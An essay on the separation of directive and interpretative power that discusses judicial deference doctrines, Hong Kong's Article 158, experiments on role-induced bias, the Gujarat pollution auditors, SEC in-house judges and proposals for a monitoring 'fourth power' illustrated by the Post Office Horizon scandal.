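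Walters checked the scores by asking twelve people to rate the vagueness of sentences with extreme scores, and their ratings systematically matched the computer's. He compared each agency with itself because rules on air pollution and on discrimination differ for reasons unrelated to deference. In some versions of the analysis, he also adjusted for the vagueness of the rule's preamble, as a rough measure of how vague the subject was. The results held when he looked for later turning points in 2005 and 2011. Agencies that had recently won deference in court also did not generally write vaguer rules afterwards, although one measure, polysemy, rose after two years.

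The evidence on laxity is more mixed than the table suggests. Average laxity was higher after 1997 than before, as Manning would have expected, but its trend turned down. Three of the four measures don't support his prediction, and a survey that Walters cites suggests why. Only 53% of the officials who draft rules recognised the doctrine by name, and it can hardly influence how people write rules if they have never heard of it.

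Still, failing to find an effect doesn't prove there isn't one. The doctrine dates from 1945 and only surged in prominence in 1997. Walters also had to leave out independent agencies such as the SEC, because his list came from a White House review that did not cover them. In *Testing the Effects of Auer Deference*, Bonett calls the study commendable but raises the possibility of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups hides a trend that exists within each one. Comparing each agency with itself guards against this between agencies but not within them. For example, if an agency's technical and policy rules both grew vaguer while it wrote a larger share of technical rules, its average vagueness might not change.

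Counting words also misses some of the open wording that causes disputes. The first measure's list has eighteen entries, but it includes neither "unsafe" nor "relevant", the word over which Kisor lost his back payments. The measure of broad categories may catch some of these words, but a word often looks precise until an awkward case arises.

Walters tested whether agencies write vague rules, while Boer and Sileno worry about how directors read them. These are separate issues because an agency can use an ambiguity it didn't plan. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Response to Prof. Ronald Levin on 'Auer Deference'* also separates them. It gives up one criticism of deference but maintains that deference lets agencies take procedural shortcuts. Its example is the Environmental Protection Agency's revision of its regional haze rule, in which the agency expressly relied on *Auer*.

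Walters' explanation for his result even gives some reason to expect the short-circuit. He argues that officials concentrate on immediate problems and undervalue distant benefits. Such officials will seldom write a vague rule in the hope of exploiting it in ten years, but they benefit at once from reading a rule generously when it stands in the way of this month's closure. Huq observes in *Separation of Powers Metatheory* that theories in this field depend on what they assume motivates officials, whether law, partisan ambition, loyalty to an institution or defence of turf. The short-circuit requires only that officials want to get on with their work, whereas Manning's prediction assumed that they maximise their power over decades.

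### Legislatures that keep interpretation

In the French Revolution, reformers distrusted judges more than lawmakers because the high courts of the old regime had obstructed royal reforms and issued general rules of their own. Under a statute of August 1790, courts could not make such rules and were to ask the legislature whenever they thought a law needed interpreting. A court could use this procedure, called the *référé législatif* (reference to the legislature), on its own initiative. It became compulsory when the national court of cassation had quashed two judgments in the same case and a third court still insisted on the rejected view. The legislature then had to declare what the law meant.

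The arrangement had the problem Rousseau had seen in letting lawmakers interpret their own laws. Litigants had to wait for an assembly to consider their dispute, and the legislators knew whose case would depend on their answer. The Civil Code of 1804 discouraged voluntary references by making it an offence for a judge to refuse to decide a case on the pretext that the law was silent or obscure. In 1807 Napoleon transferred compulsory references to the government, acting through its Council of State, which gave the executive the final say on the hardest questions. The high court did not get the final say until a statute of 1837. The French experience shows that taking interpretation away from courts can end with the executive holding it, though it offers little evidence on whether legislators bend their own laws.

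Hong Kong is a modern example. Its Basic Law, which China's National People's Congress enacted in 1990, works as the territory's constitution. Article 158 gives the power to interpret it to the Congress's Standing Committee, a smaller body that meets throughout the year. Hong Kong's courts may also interpret the Basic Law when deciding cases. But before giving a final judgment that depends on a provision about Beijing's responsibilities or its relationship with the territory, they must ask the Standing Committee what the provision means. The committee interpreted the Basic Law five times between 1999 and 2016, but only the 2011 interpretation was requested by the territory's highest court.

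The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress first interpreted Hong Kong's Basic Law after the Hong Kong government lost a case. In January 1999 the Court of Final Appeal ruled that many children born on the mainland to Hong Kong residents had a right to live in the territory. The government estimated that the ruling could admit 1.67 million people over a decade and asked Beijing for help. In June the Standing Committee adopted a narrower reading. Article 158 protects judgments that courts have already given, so the families who had won kept their rights, but others in the same position did not get them. The government was able to seek a different interpretation from another body after losing in court, an option that a landlord who loses before a tribunal does not have.

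In 2016 two newly elected legislators altered their oaths of office to support independence for Hong Kong, and the government went to court to remove them. Before the judge ruled, the Standing Committee issued an interpretation of the law that disqualified anyone who takes the oath insincerely or changes its words, and barred them from taking it again. The judge removed both legislators and said he would have done so without the interpretation. The interpretation probably mattered more for four other legislators, who had taken their oaths before the committee issued it and lost their seats in 2017 when a court applied it to them.

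Defenders of Article 158 can argue that Chinese constitutional law treats interpretation as part of legislative work, and that the Basic Law made the arrangement public years before Britain handed over Hong Kong. But two features make it riskier than Auer deference. An American judge can reject an agency's reading as unreasonable, whereas the Court of Final Appeal accepted in December 1999 that the Standing Committee's interpretations bind it. The Communist Party also leads both the Standing Committee and the central government, so the body that interprets the Basic Law is not independent of the one that sets policy towards Hong Kong. Article 158 therefore combines law-making with interpretation and comes close to combining direction with interpretation too.

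### Prosecutors and judges in one agency

The third combination lets one body both accuse and judge. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, can make rules, investigate a company, issue a complaint against it under those rules, prosecute the complaint and decide whether the company broke the rules.

Congress dealt with this in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 by separating people within the agency. In formal hearings, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide it or advise whoever does, except openly as a witness or counsel. The official who hears the evidence may not consult anyone privately about the disputed facts or be supervised by the investigators or prosecutors. In Mill Street, the inspector who built the case against the landlord could testify about the staircase but could not discuss the case privately with the hearing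 officer afterwards.

The Act exempts the people at the top of an agency from this separation, so members of a commission may vote to bring a complaint and later decide the appeal. The separation therefore protects the findings of fact better than it protects the final interpretation of the law, which belongs to officials who also choose the agency's targets. Section 7 of the 2025 order makes no exception for hearing officers, who are employees of the executive branch. Read literally, it binds them to the Attorney General's interpretation of the statute, even though prosecutors may not supervise them. A hearing officer could answer that the order also promises to respect existing law.

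In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court considered whether the Constitution allows the same body to investigate a case and judge it. Wisconsin's medical board had investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, and planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. Larkin argued that the board could not judge him fairly after gathering the evidence against him. The justices unanimously disagreed. They presumed that officials who judge are honest, and held that combining investigation with judgment does not by itself violate due process. Someone in Larkin's position must also show that the officials have a financial interest or a personal grudge, for example, or that other circumstances make the risk of bias too high. The Court pointed out that judges issue arrest warrants after finding probable cause and may then preside at the trial.

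The comparison with judges leaves out what matters most here, the decision-maker's stake in the outcome. A judge who issues a warrant is responding to a police request and loses nothing if the accused later goes free. The Wisconsin board chose to investigate Larkin, and would have had to admit publicly that its suspicions were mistaken if it cleared him. But it had less at stake than the head of the housing office, since a medical board has no programme that depends on suspending a particular number of doctors.

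*Withrow* is good authority on what American law allows, and Kagan cited it for that purpose in her part of *Kisor*. But it is weak evidence of how officials behave, because the justices presumed honesty and left the accused to prove otherwise, which is nearly impossible in a single pending case. Agencies' success rates before their own judges at least cover many decisions. Critics cited those rates before the Court sent some SEC penalty cases to juries in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024).

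## Experiments and statistics on partial interpreters

The presumption in *Withrow* that officials judge honestly is hard to test in a single case, because nobody knows what an impartial official would have decided. Experimenters therefore give two groups the same documents but different reasons to prefer an answer, and compare the results. If they assign people to the groups at random, a systematic difference between the groups must come from the role or the stake.

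### A motorcycle accident in Texas

Linda Babcock and three colleagues used this method in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew their files were identical. Before negotiating, each student wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded (it was $30,560). A guess within $5,000 of the judge's award earned a dollar, so both students had a reason to be accurate.

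The pair then had half an hour to reach a deal. According to Autor's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar, every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and the judge's award applied if time ran out.

Some students learned whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver before reading the file. Others learned only after reading it and making their guesses, so they could not read it with a role in mind. Pairs who knew their roles while reading failed more often to settle. Autor points out that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for how much the two students' views of the case differed. This suggests that knowing their roles made students less likely to settle by changing how they understood the file, rather than by making them tougher negotiators.

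Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same file with 98 business students. In the 26 pairs who negotiated as usual, all of whom knew their roles from the start, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more than defendants did, a gap of more than two-thirds of the actual award. Of these pairs, 35% failed to settle. The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their gap was only $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and one pair (4%) failed to settle.

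Warning people about the bias had not helped in the team's earlier research. Those warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

Professionals may not do much better. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked both sides which districts were comparable to their own, and each side's answers tended to favour its own position. Deciding whether a district is comparable is much like deciding whether a flat is unsafe. But this was a survey, not an experiment, and some of the answers may have been bargaining tactics.

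Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original, participants settled less often when they knew their role before reading the case, but the effect was substantially smaller. The direction of the bias therefore looks more reliable than its size.

### Law students on a question of law

The motorcycle file mainly concerned a question of fact, whereas the argument against combining direction and interpretation is about norms. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) used a question of law. Over six semesters at two leading American law schools, 391 students held mock Supreme Court arguments in groups of three, with one student representing the government, one representing the defendants and one playing a justice. The case, *U.S. v. Newman*, concerned fund managers who had traded on leaked company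 information. Under an earlier ruling, they were guilty only if the insider who leaked it had received a personal benefit, and the two sides disagreed about what counts as one.

In most semesters, students learned their roles in class, read about 1,200 words on the case and argued it for ten minutes. They then predicted anonymously who would win. Half of the government's lawyers predicted a government victory, compared with 40% of the justices and 20% of the defendants' lawyers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the real case, so these predictions can't be checked against a ruling. But the students had received their roles more or less at random, so the 30-point gap between the two sets of lawyers means at least one set was wrong on average.

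Spamann prefers to call the bias "role-induced" rather than self-serving, because earlier research found that it persists after people have given up the role and no longer have a motive to distort their view. If playing a role is enough to cause the bias, the argument may not need to assume that the director has a stake in the reading. A housing official who has spent a morning arguing for a closure might lean towards it without caring much about the outcome.

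In the last two semesters, Spamann showed half of the students a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sets of lawyers was 26 points among students who saw the reminder and 31 points among the others who had learned their roles in class. Chance could easily explain the difference, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

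This gives some support to Waldron's assumption that one person who tries to go through the steps of government in order will eventually merge them. The Diplock judges who directed themselves as if they were a jury were also reminding themselves to change roles. Listing weaknesses worked much better in the motorcycle case, so a head of the housing office who had to write out the landlord's best argument before ruling might read the bylaw more fairly. But Spamann's students had just heard the other side's best arguments and were still biased.

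Spamann's results suggest a smaller bias than the earlier Mill Street figures, in which an independent reader allowed 10 of the 20 open closures and the head of the office allowed all 20. The government's lawyers predicted a government victory 10 percentage points more often than the justices ruled for the government, and 15 points more often than the midpoint between the two sets of lawyers. A bias of that size would add two or three closures to the independent reader's 10, rather than doubling them. Spamann notes that the 30-point gap between the two sets of lawyers is also consistent with 70% of the students having no bias.

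An official who both directs and interprets might be more biased than the students were. An official with the last word lacks the outside standard the students had, since they were predicting what a court would do. The official also has a programme to defend and years to grow attached to it. But an official who has to publish reasons may take more care than a student filling in an anonymous survey.

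### Biased questions and independent listeners

A separate judge may not be enough if the director's staff collect the evidence. Autor describes a 2003 experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which some volunteers followed instructions to steal $100 from a cabinet and others only knocked on the door of the room. Other volunteers interrogated them. The researchers told some interrogators that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that only 20% were. Those expecting guilt were more likely to conclude that their suspect was guilty, and interrogators reported pressing hardest when the suspect was innocent.

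Observers who then listened to recordings of the interviews judged 40% of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt, and 30% when the interrogator had expected innocence. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so it is only suggestive. But if it is real, the recordings passed some of the interrogators' bias on to independent listeners. A tribunal in Mill Street would face a similar problem if an inspector who was sure that the flat was dangerous photographed the staircase but not the working alarms.

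### Auditors chosen by the plants they inspect

Researchers can rarely change who appoints and pays the officials in a real institution, but they did so in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required certain heavily polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Among other safeguards, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing false reports. Even so, plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost.

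Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for about half of a group of 473 plants, which they selected at random. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
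- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, engineers also rechecked a sample of those plants. Auditors had reported 93% of them as within the legal limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

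The reform cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the drop did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting remained. In the reformed group, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

Plants also polluted less once the regulator received better information. About six months after the last audits, average emissions in the reformed group were 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group. The reductions were mostly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, which face the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings,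 which account for part of the average effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The experiment concerns how auditors declare facts rather than how they interpret rules. The particle limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre, which leaves an auditor nothing to interpret. In Boer and Sileno's terms, the auditors' work is closest to declarative power, since an audit report turns a claim about emissions into an official finding on which the regulator can act. Under the old system, the auditors reported wrong numbers, in some cases probably without having measured anything.

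The Gujarat results don't measure whether vague norms make bias worse, though one might expect them to. An auditor has to lie to pass a dirty plant, while an official who reads "unsafe" generously can sincerely believe that reading. Only part of the Gujarat remedy would carry over to vague norms. A city could assign tribunal members at random and pay them from a central fund. Repeating the work would be less useful, because a second lawyer's different reading of "unsafe" wouldn't show that the first was dishonest.

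We also can't credit the whole improvement to independence, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and could not separate their effects. When the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the auditors probably responded to checks and rewards as well as to the change in who paid them.

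Still, the old system already separated the roles. Each plant decided how much to pollute, and a different firm certified the result. The separation failed because the certifier depended on the plant for its income, much as the Office of Legal Counsel in 2002 depended on the President it advised. Adam Smith's view that a judge's salary should not depend on the executive's goodwill applies equally to firms that certify pollution.

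### The SEC before its own judges

The dispute over whether the SEC's in-house judges favour the agency relies on its win rates, because no one has randomly assigned securities defendants to those judges. Win rates are harder to interpret than they look.

Before 2010, the SEC had to sue in federal court to fine people and companies not registered with it, such as most executives accused of accounting fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed it to seek these fines before its own administrative law judges instead. In 2013, around the time of several embarrassing defeats at trial, the SEC's enforcement director announced that it would bring more cases before those judges. The Wall Street Journal then compared the SEC's results in the two venues. According to a summary by the law firm Burr, a May 2015 article put the SEC's success rate before its own judges at 90% and reported a retired judge's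 allegations of bias. The newspaper's later count, summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute, covered the five years to September 2015 and showed a smaller but still substantial difference between the venues.

Velikonja (2017), in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?*, examined enforcement actions against 10,967 defendants and found almost no difference.

| Count | Period | SEC wins in-house | SEC wins in federal court |
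|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, trials | Fiscal 2012 | 90% | 75% |
| Wall Street Journal, trials | Fiscal 2013 | 100% | 63% |
| Wall Street Journal, contested cases | October 2010 to September 2015 | 86% | 70% |
| Velikonja | Fiscal 2007 to 2015 | 90% | 88% |

Velikonja gives two main explanations for the gap the newspaper reported. The first is that the two kinds of judge hear different cases. Insider trading and accounting fraud are harder for the SEC to prove in either venue, and it brings those cases mostly in court. Suppose both kinds of judge side with the SEC in 95% of simple cases and 75% of hard ones. If nine-tenths of the in-house cases are simple but only half of the court cases are, the SEC will win 93% of the time in-house and 85% in court, even though the two kinds of judge are equally strict.

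The second explanation is that the newspaper left out summary judgments, in which a court decides a case without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. Most SEC cases that a judge decides end this way, and counting them raises the agency's success rate in court. There are also too few trials to give a stable success rate. Velikonja reports that the SEC won against only 5 of 14 defendants at trial between October 2013 and January 2014, and then against 32 of 35 over the next two years. A newspaper comparing forums would have found a large home advantage in the first period and hardly any in the second.

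These corrections refute the Wall Street Journal's evidence, but Velikonja warns that they do not prove the in-house judges are impartial. The SEC chooses where to bring each case. If it sent its weaker cases in-house, as the newspaper alleged, and still won 90% of them, its own judges would have favored it more than the courts did. Defendants also respond to the SEC's choice, since someone who expects to lose in-house may settle and so not be counted.

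Other evidence has similar gaps. The SEC's Inspector General reported in January 2016 that it had found no evidence for the retired judge's allegations, but the Inspector General's office is part of the SEC. Zaring, in *An Empirical Study of the Record of the SEC's ALJs*, read five years of the in-house judges' opinions and concluded that they were unbiased. A reader of opinions can spot a judge who ignores the defence, but is less likely to spot one who resolves close questions in the SEC's favour and explains each answer well. *Legal Outcomes and Home-Court Advantage* proposes a better comparison. It uses the text of cases to identify those that the 2010 law made likely to move in-house, then compares changes in their outcomes with changes in the outcomes of the rest.

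Even a reliable finding of no bias would fit the short-circuit argument fairly well, because the in-house judges do not choose the SEC's targets and the law keeps them apart from its prosecutors. If they rule much as federal judges do, separation inside an agency may be enough for that stage of a case. Velikonja's comparison does not test the commissioners, who combine the roles more fully.

The Supreme Court settled part of the matter in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) without resolving the dispute over the statistics. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, tried the case in-house and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The justices held, six to three, that the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases, entitles a defendant to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. They reasoned that such a claim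 closely resembles an ordinary fraud lawsuit and that the penalty is meant to punish, an argument that would hold even if in-house judges were perfectly fair.

*Jarkesy* still changes who interprets. In a federal court, a jury decides what the defendant did and a judge with life tenure explains what the law requires, and neither works for the SEC. The ruling leaves the agency free to use its own judges for some other matters, such as barring a broker from the industry.

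### Constitutions in 71 countries

*Judicial Checks and Balances* (La Porta, López-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2004) compares 71 countries to examine whether independent courts make a difference to states, using rules found mainly in their constitutions. Its index of judicial independence gives a country credit if its highest judges serve for long terms or for life, if the top judges who hear disputes with the government do too, and if past decisions count as a source of law. A second index, of constitutional review, measures how far judges can review legislation and how hard the constitution is to change.

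They compared these indices with seven measures of freedom. The economic measures included the security of property and the number of steps needed to start a business, and the political ones included ratings of democracy and human rights.

On the index of judicial independence, the United States scores one and Vietnam scores zero. A gap that large was associated with a difference of 2.2 points on a five-point rating of property rights and 3.7 points on a ten-point rating of democracy. After La Porta and colleagues adjusted for income, distance from the equator, and ethnic and linguistic diversity, the difference in property rights was still 1.9 points. Constitutional review was associated with greater political freedom but had no clear relation to most of the economic measures.

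Judicial independence is probably the closest measure in national data of a separation between directive and interpretative power, since it limits the executive's control over the people who interpret the law. But the index also gives countries a higher score if judges can make law, a combination that Sunstein's fifth proposition forbids. Leaving that element out weakened some of the results but did not change the overall pattern.

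Causation is a bigger problem, because free countries may adopt independent courts because they are already free. A government that accepts limits on its power might both give judges life tenure and leave newspapers alone, and the tenure would then result from the government's restraint rather than cause it. La Porta and colleagues answer that constitutions usually came first. Many countries took their legal institutions from a colonial power or a foreign model, and constitutions change slowly, while freedom can change within a few years. They also separately examined countries whose constitutions had not changed since 1980.

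This makes it less likely that freedom in the 1990s produced the constitutions, but a common cause could still have produced both. Britain's former colonies, for example, tended to inherit independent judges along with juries and a preference for private contracts over regulation. When La Porta and colleagues took legal origins into account, judicial independence explained the whole difference in property rights between countries with English and French legal traditions. The relation between judicial independence and the regulation of business and employment became marginal at best. Legal traditions and constitutional measures, considered all together, generally could not account for the differences in political freedom between countries.

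Constitutional texts are also an imperfect guide to practice. A president can threaten a judge despite life tenure on paper, and judges without it may be safe. Britain, Finland and North Korea all had no judicial review of legislation on this measure, so a country can evidently be free without it. La Porta and colleagues cite a narrower comparison by Besley and Payne, who found that elected judges in American states pursued more populist policies on employment discrimination than appointed ones. Elected judges depend on voters rather than on the executive, but the finding suggests that whoever controls a judge's job can influence the judge's decisions.

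### Individuals, organisations and states

The evidence is strongest for individuals. Experiments with random assignment show that less than an hour in a role can change how people judge both facts and law, though the replication and the many students who seemed unbiased suggest that the change is often modest. For organisations, there is strong evidence from Gujarat that auditors report facts more truthfully when the firms they inspect no longer choose and pay them. The SEC's win rates cannot show whether the same is true of interpreting law. States with independent courts tend to have more freedom, but comparing constitutions cannot establish how much one contributes to the other.

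None of these studies tests the exact combination that worries Boer and Sileno, in which one actor sets the goal and also makes the final decision on what an unclear norm means. A city could test it by randomly assigning half of its disputed closures to a tribunal, leaving the other half to the head of the housing office, and comparing how many each allowed. Random assignment would prevent the office from steering its weak cases towards itself.

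## Who checks the interpreter, and which other powers need separating

If a tribunal had the last word on which flats are "unsafe", the head of the housing office could no longer stretch the term, but the tribunal could. Benjamin Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, said in a 1717 sermon to King George I that whoever has "an absolute authority to interpret" a law is the true lawgiver, not the person who first wrote or spoke it. He was attacking churchmen who claimed binding authority to interpret Christ's laws, which he thought would put them in Christ's place. American lawyers later applied the remark to judges. If it is true of judges, taking interpretation away from the director only changes who makes the law.

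### Brutus and the uncorrectable court

In early 1788, while New Yorkers were debating whether to ratify the United States Constitution, a critic writing as Brutus made a similar complaint about the proposed Supreme Court. He pointed out that English judges also had secure jobs, but they could not set aside an Act of Parliament, and the House of Lords could correct their mistakes. American judges would have nobody above them, which would make them "independent of the people, of the legislature, and of every power under heaven". Brutus also expected them to have a stake in how they read the Constitution, because every extension of federal power would make the federal courts more important.

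Hoadly's claim depends on the word "absolute", and the usual replies to Brutus give reasons to think a court's authority is not absolute. Courts can rule only on cases that someone brings to them. The tribunal in Mill Street might have an ambitious theory of safety, but it can apply the theory only to the flats in those cases. This restrains a local tribunal more than it restrains the US Supreme Court, which picks about 60 cases a year from several thousand petitions. Judges also usually publish their reasons, unlike the government lawyers who interpreted the torture statute in 2002. Publication lets critics attack the reasoning, though it can't stop a majority that is content with a bad argument.

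Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 78 that judges control neither the army nor the budget and have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". A court can therefore do little on its own, but for the same reason it cannot stop an executive willing to ignore it.

The best reply, where it applies, is that a legislature can answer a ruling with a new law. Hamilton explained in *no. 81* that lawmakers may not reverse a judgment already made but may set a new rule for future cases, as California's legislature did after Steven Spriggs won his case about the map on his phone. This works badly when a court interprets a constitution. The Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and it took until 1913 to amend the Constitution to allow one. Hoadly's worry is therefore much more serious for constitutional courts than for a housing tribunal, because the council could replace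 the tribunal's reading of "unsafe" at its next meeting.

Someone also has to appoint and discipline the interpreters. Many countries have moved these jobs from ministers to judicial councils to keep politics out. Kosar, Sipulova and Kadlec (2024), in *The Case for Judicial Councils as Fourth Branch Institutions*, distinguish councils that judges control, councils that politicians control, councils that mix the branches, and councils that form a separate branch. They warn of politicisation and of "corporativism", in which judges run the courts in their own interest. Giving the job to judges reduces politicisation but increases corporativism, so a council doesn't solve the problem of finding a neutral supervisor, but it can at least prevent people who want a particular ruling from choosing the judge.

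### Herring boats and *Loper Bright*

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) reopened the dispute over who should have the final say on what statutes mean. Federal law lets the National Marine Fisheries Service put observers on fishing boats to collect data. It requires boats in certain fisheries to pay for the observers, but doesn't mention Atlantic herring. The agency read the law as letting it require herring boats to pay as well, at up to about $710 a day.

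The *Chevron* doctrine, which dated from 1984, was the counterpart of *Auer* deference for statutes. It required judges to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court abolished *Chevron* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to decide questions of law for themselves, and that agencies have "no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities". Judges may still consider an agency's view. Congress may also still give an agency discretion, and courts then check only that the agency stays within the limits of that discretion.

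Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that many such questions are hardly legal at all. One of her examples was the question of when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a law on biological drugs. She argued that an agency scientist is more likely than a judge to give a sensible answer, and that judges who insist on answering it themselves are in effect making policy. In her view, the Court had replaced a rule of judicial humility with "judicial hubris".

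Roberts has the stronger argument about stakes. The fisheries agency wanted observers but lacked the money for them, so it had an interest in reading the statute as letting it bill someone else. Boer and Sileno's reasoning counts against deferring to such a reading. But Kagan's objection is close to Hoadly's, and the majority's reasoning doesn't resolve it. Under *Chevron*, a new administration could replace an agency's reading with a different reasonable one. A court's reading stays until judges overrule it or Congress amends the statute. A divided Congress may not do that for years, and voters can't do much about it in the meantime.

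Fisheries managers depend on the observers to find out what the boats have caught, no matter who interprets the fishing law. Judges similarly depend on other people's observations, and several writers think this dependence calls for a separation of its own.

### A fourth power

In *From trias to tetras politica*, De Mulder and Meijer (2012) argue that three branches are no longer enough when governments apply law by computer. They describe a new generation of law, "legal mass customization", in which large information systems interact with many people and apply the rules to each of them. Their case study is Dutch and European immigration policy. They think such systems let legislators limit the power of both judges and administrators, and that no branch has the formal task of supervising power on that scale. They therefore propose a fourth power to monitor and correct it.

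A 2024 essay by Albert Meijer, as summarised in AlgoSoc's *Plea for the introduction of a 'monitorial power'*, explains that courts can miss unfair patterns because judges look at individual cases. Suppose a fraud-detection system picks out 3% of families with a foreign nationality for investigation, but 1% of other families. Every family it picks has made some mistake on a form, so a judge who hears any one case may correctly find that the office had grounds to investigate. The unfairness appears only when someone compares the two rates, and no single family has the data to do that.

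The essay's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The country's highest administrative court, though independent, didn't protect them. Until 2019 it accepted that parents who had made small errors could be required to repay the whole benefit. The scandal was a failure of interpretation as well as monitoring, so a fourth power would have addressed only part of the problem.

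Boer and Sileno accept the proposal for a monitoring power. In their model, courts mostly act after someone who feels wronged brings a complaint, which leaves monitoring to everyone. Online platforms and merged government databases change this, because whoever runs them can watch many people before anyone complains. Boer and Sileno say the proposal should also cover registering power, the power to record institutional facts. They assign attention power, which determines what people notice, to the media, whose outlets generally compete for it. They don't call either power a branch, and it's hard to see how the press could be one without losing the independence that makes it useful.

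Boer and Sileno's interest in registration comes partly from blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers keep without a bank or notary in charge. "Smart contracts" are programs that carry out agreements on such a ledger. Boer and Sileno object that, with these programs, interpretation cannot correct direction when a case arises that the designers didn't foresee. For example, a program that locks out any tenant whose rent is late may act before a judge can decide that a bank failure excuses the delay.

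Whoever controls monitoring can decide an outcome without changing what a rule means. Boer and Sileno draw on work by the legal economists Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Gerrit De Geest, who compare rewards with punishments when monitoring is imperfect. A person whom nobody checks counts as not having complied under a system of rewards, but as having complied under a system of punishments. If Mill Street's landlord needs an inspection to get a safety grant, the housing office can deny the grant by never sending an inspector. If the office needs an inspection to close the flat, it can protect a favoured landlord in the same way, and the tribunal may never hear of either case.

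### The Post Office's records

The British Post Office shows how whoever controls the records can mislead a judge who is independent and interprets the law correctly. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by a Fujitsu-owned company, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded it from the people who ran the branches. English law allows private prosecutions, so over the following years the Post Office itself prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. It was therefore the supposed victim, the prosecutor and the keeper of the main evidence, but not the judge.

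The Post Office could win convictions without anyone distorting the definition of theft, because the courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability and had failed to investigate or disclose them properly. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute, although overturning convictions is normally the courts' job.

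A monitoring body that could see all the prosecutions together might have asked why so many people with clean records had apparently started stealing just as a new computer system arrived. It would also have needed the right to demand the error logs, since the number of prosecutions alone can't show that the software was at fault.

Such a body would hold a great deal of power itself. Boer and Sileno warn that careless centralisation of data can let people use it in ways its suppliers never intended, and an office that watches every benefit claim would be a tempting place to do that. The essay that AlgoSoc summarises suggests building on the National Ombudsman and the Court of Audit, with more authority and independence, rather than creating a new body. According to the book *The new fourth branch*, constitutions written this century typically include comparable institutions to protect democracy,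 such as election commissions, anti-corruption agencies or ombuds offices. It's safer for such a monitor to publish its findings and take cases to court than to impose penalties, which would let it both choose the targets and judge them.

### Parliaments that join two branches

Many stable democracies do without one of the three separations, the one between the executive and the legislature. In a parliamentary system, the government needs the support of a majority in the legislature, and its ministers usually sit there. Walter Bagehot wrote in 1867 that the secret of the English constitution was the "nearly complete fusion" of executive and legislative power. *De trias als doctrine, als praktijk en als regels* explains that Dutch scholars use the term *duas politica* for the two branches increasingly acting as a block, with the courts as its check.

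Britain has meanwhile separated its judges further from Parliament and the cabinet. Until 2009 its highest court was a committee of the House of Lords, a chamber of Parliament, and until a few years before that a cabinet minister, the Lord Chancellor, could sit on it. This fits Boer and Sileno's emphasis on separating interpretation from direction. If all three separations mattered equally, parliamentary countries should be doing much worse than they are.

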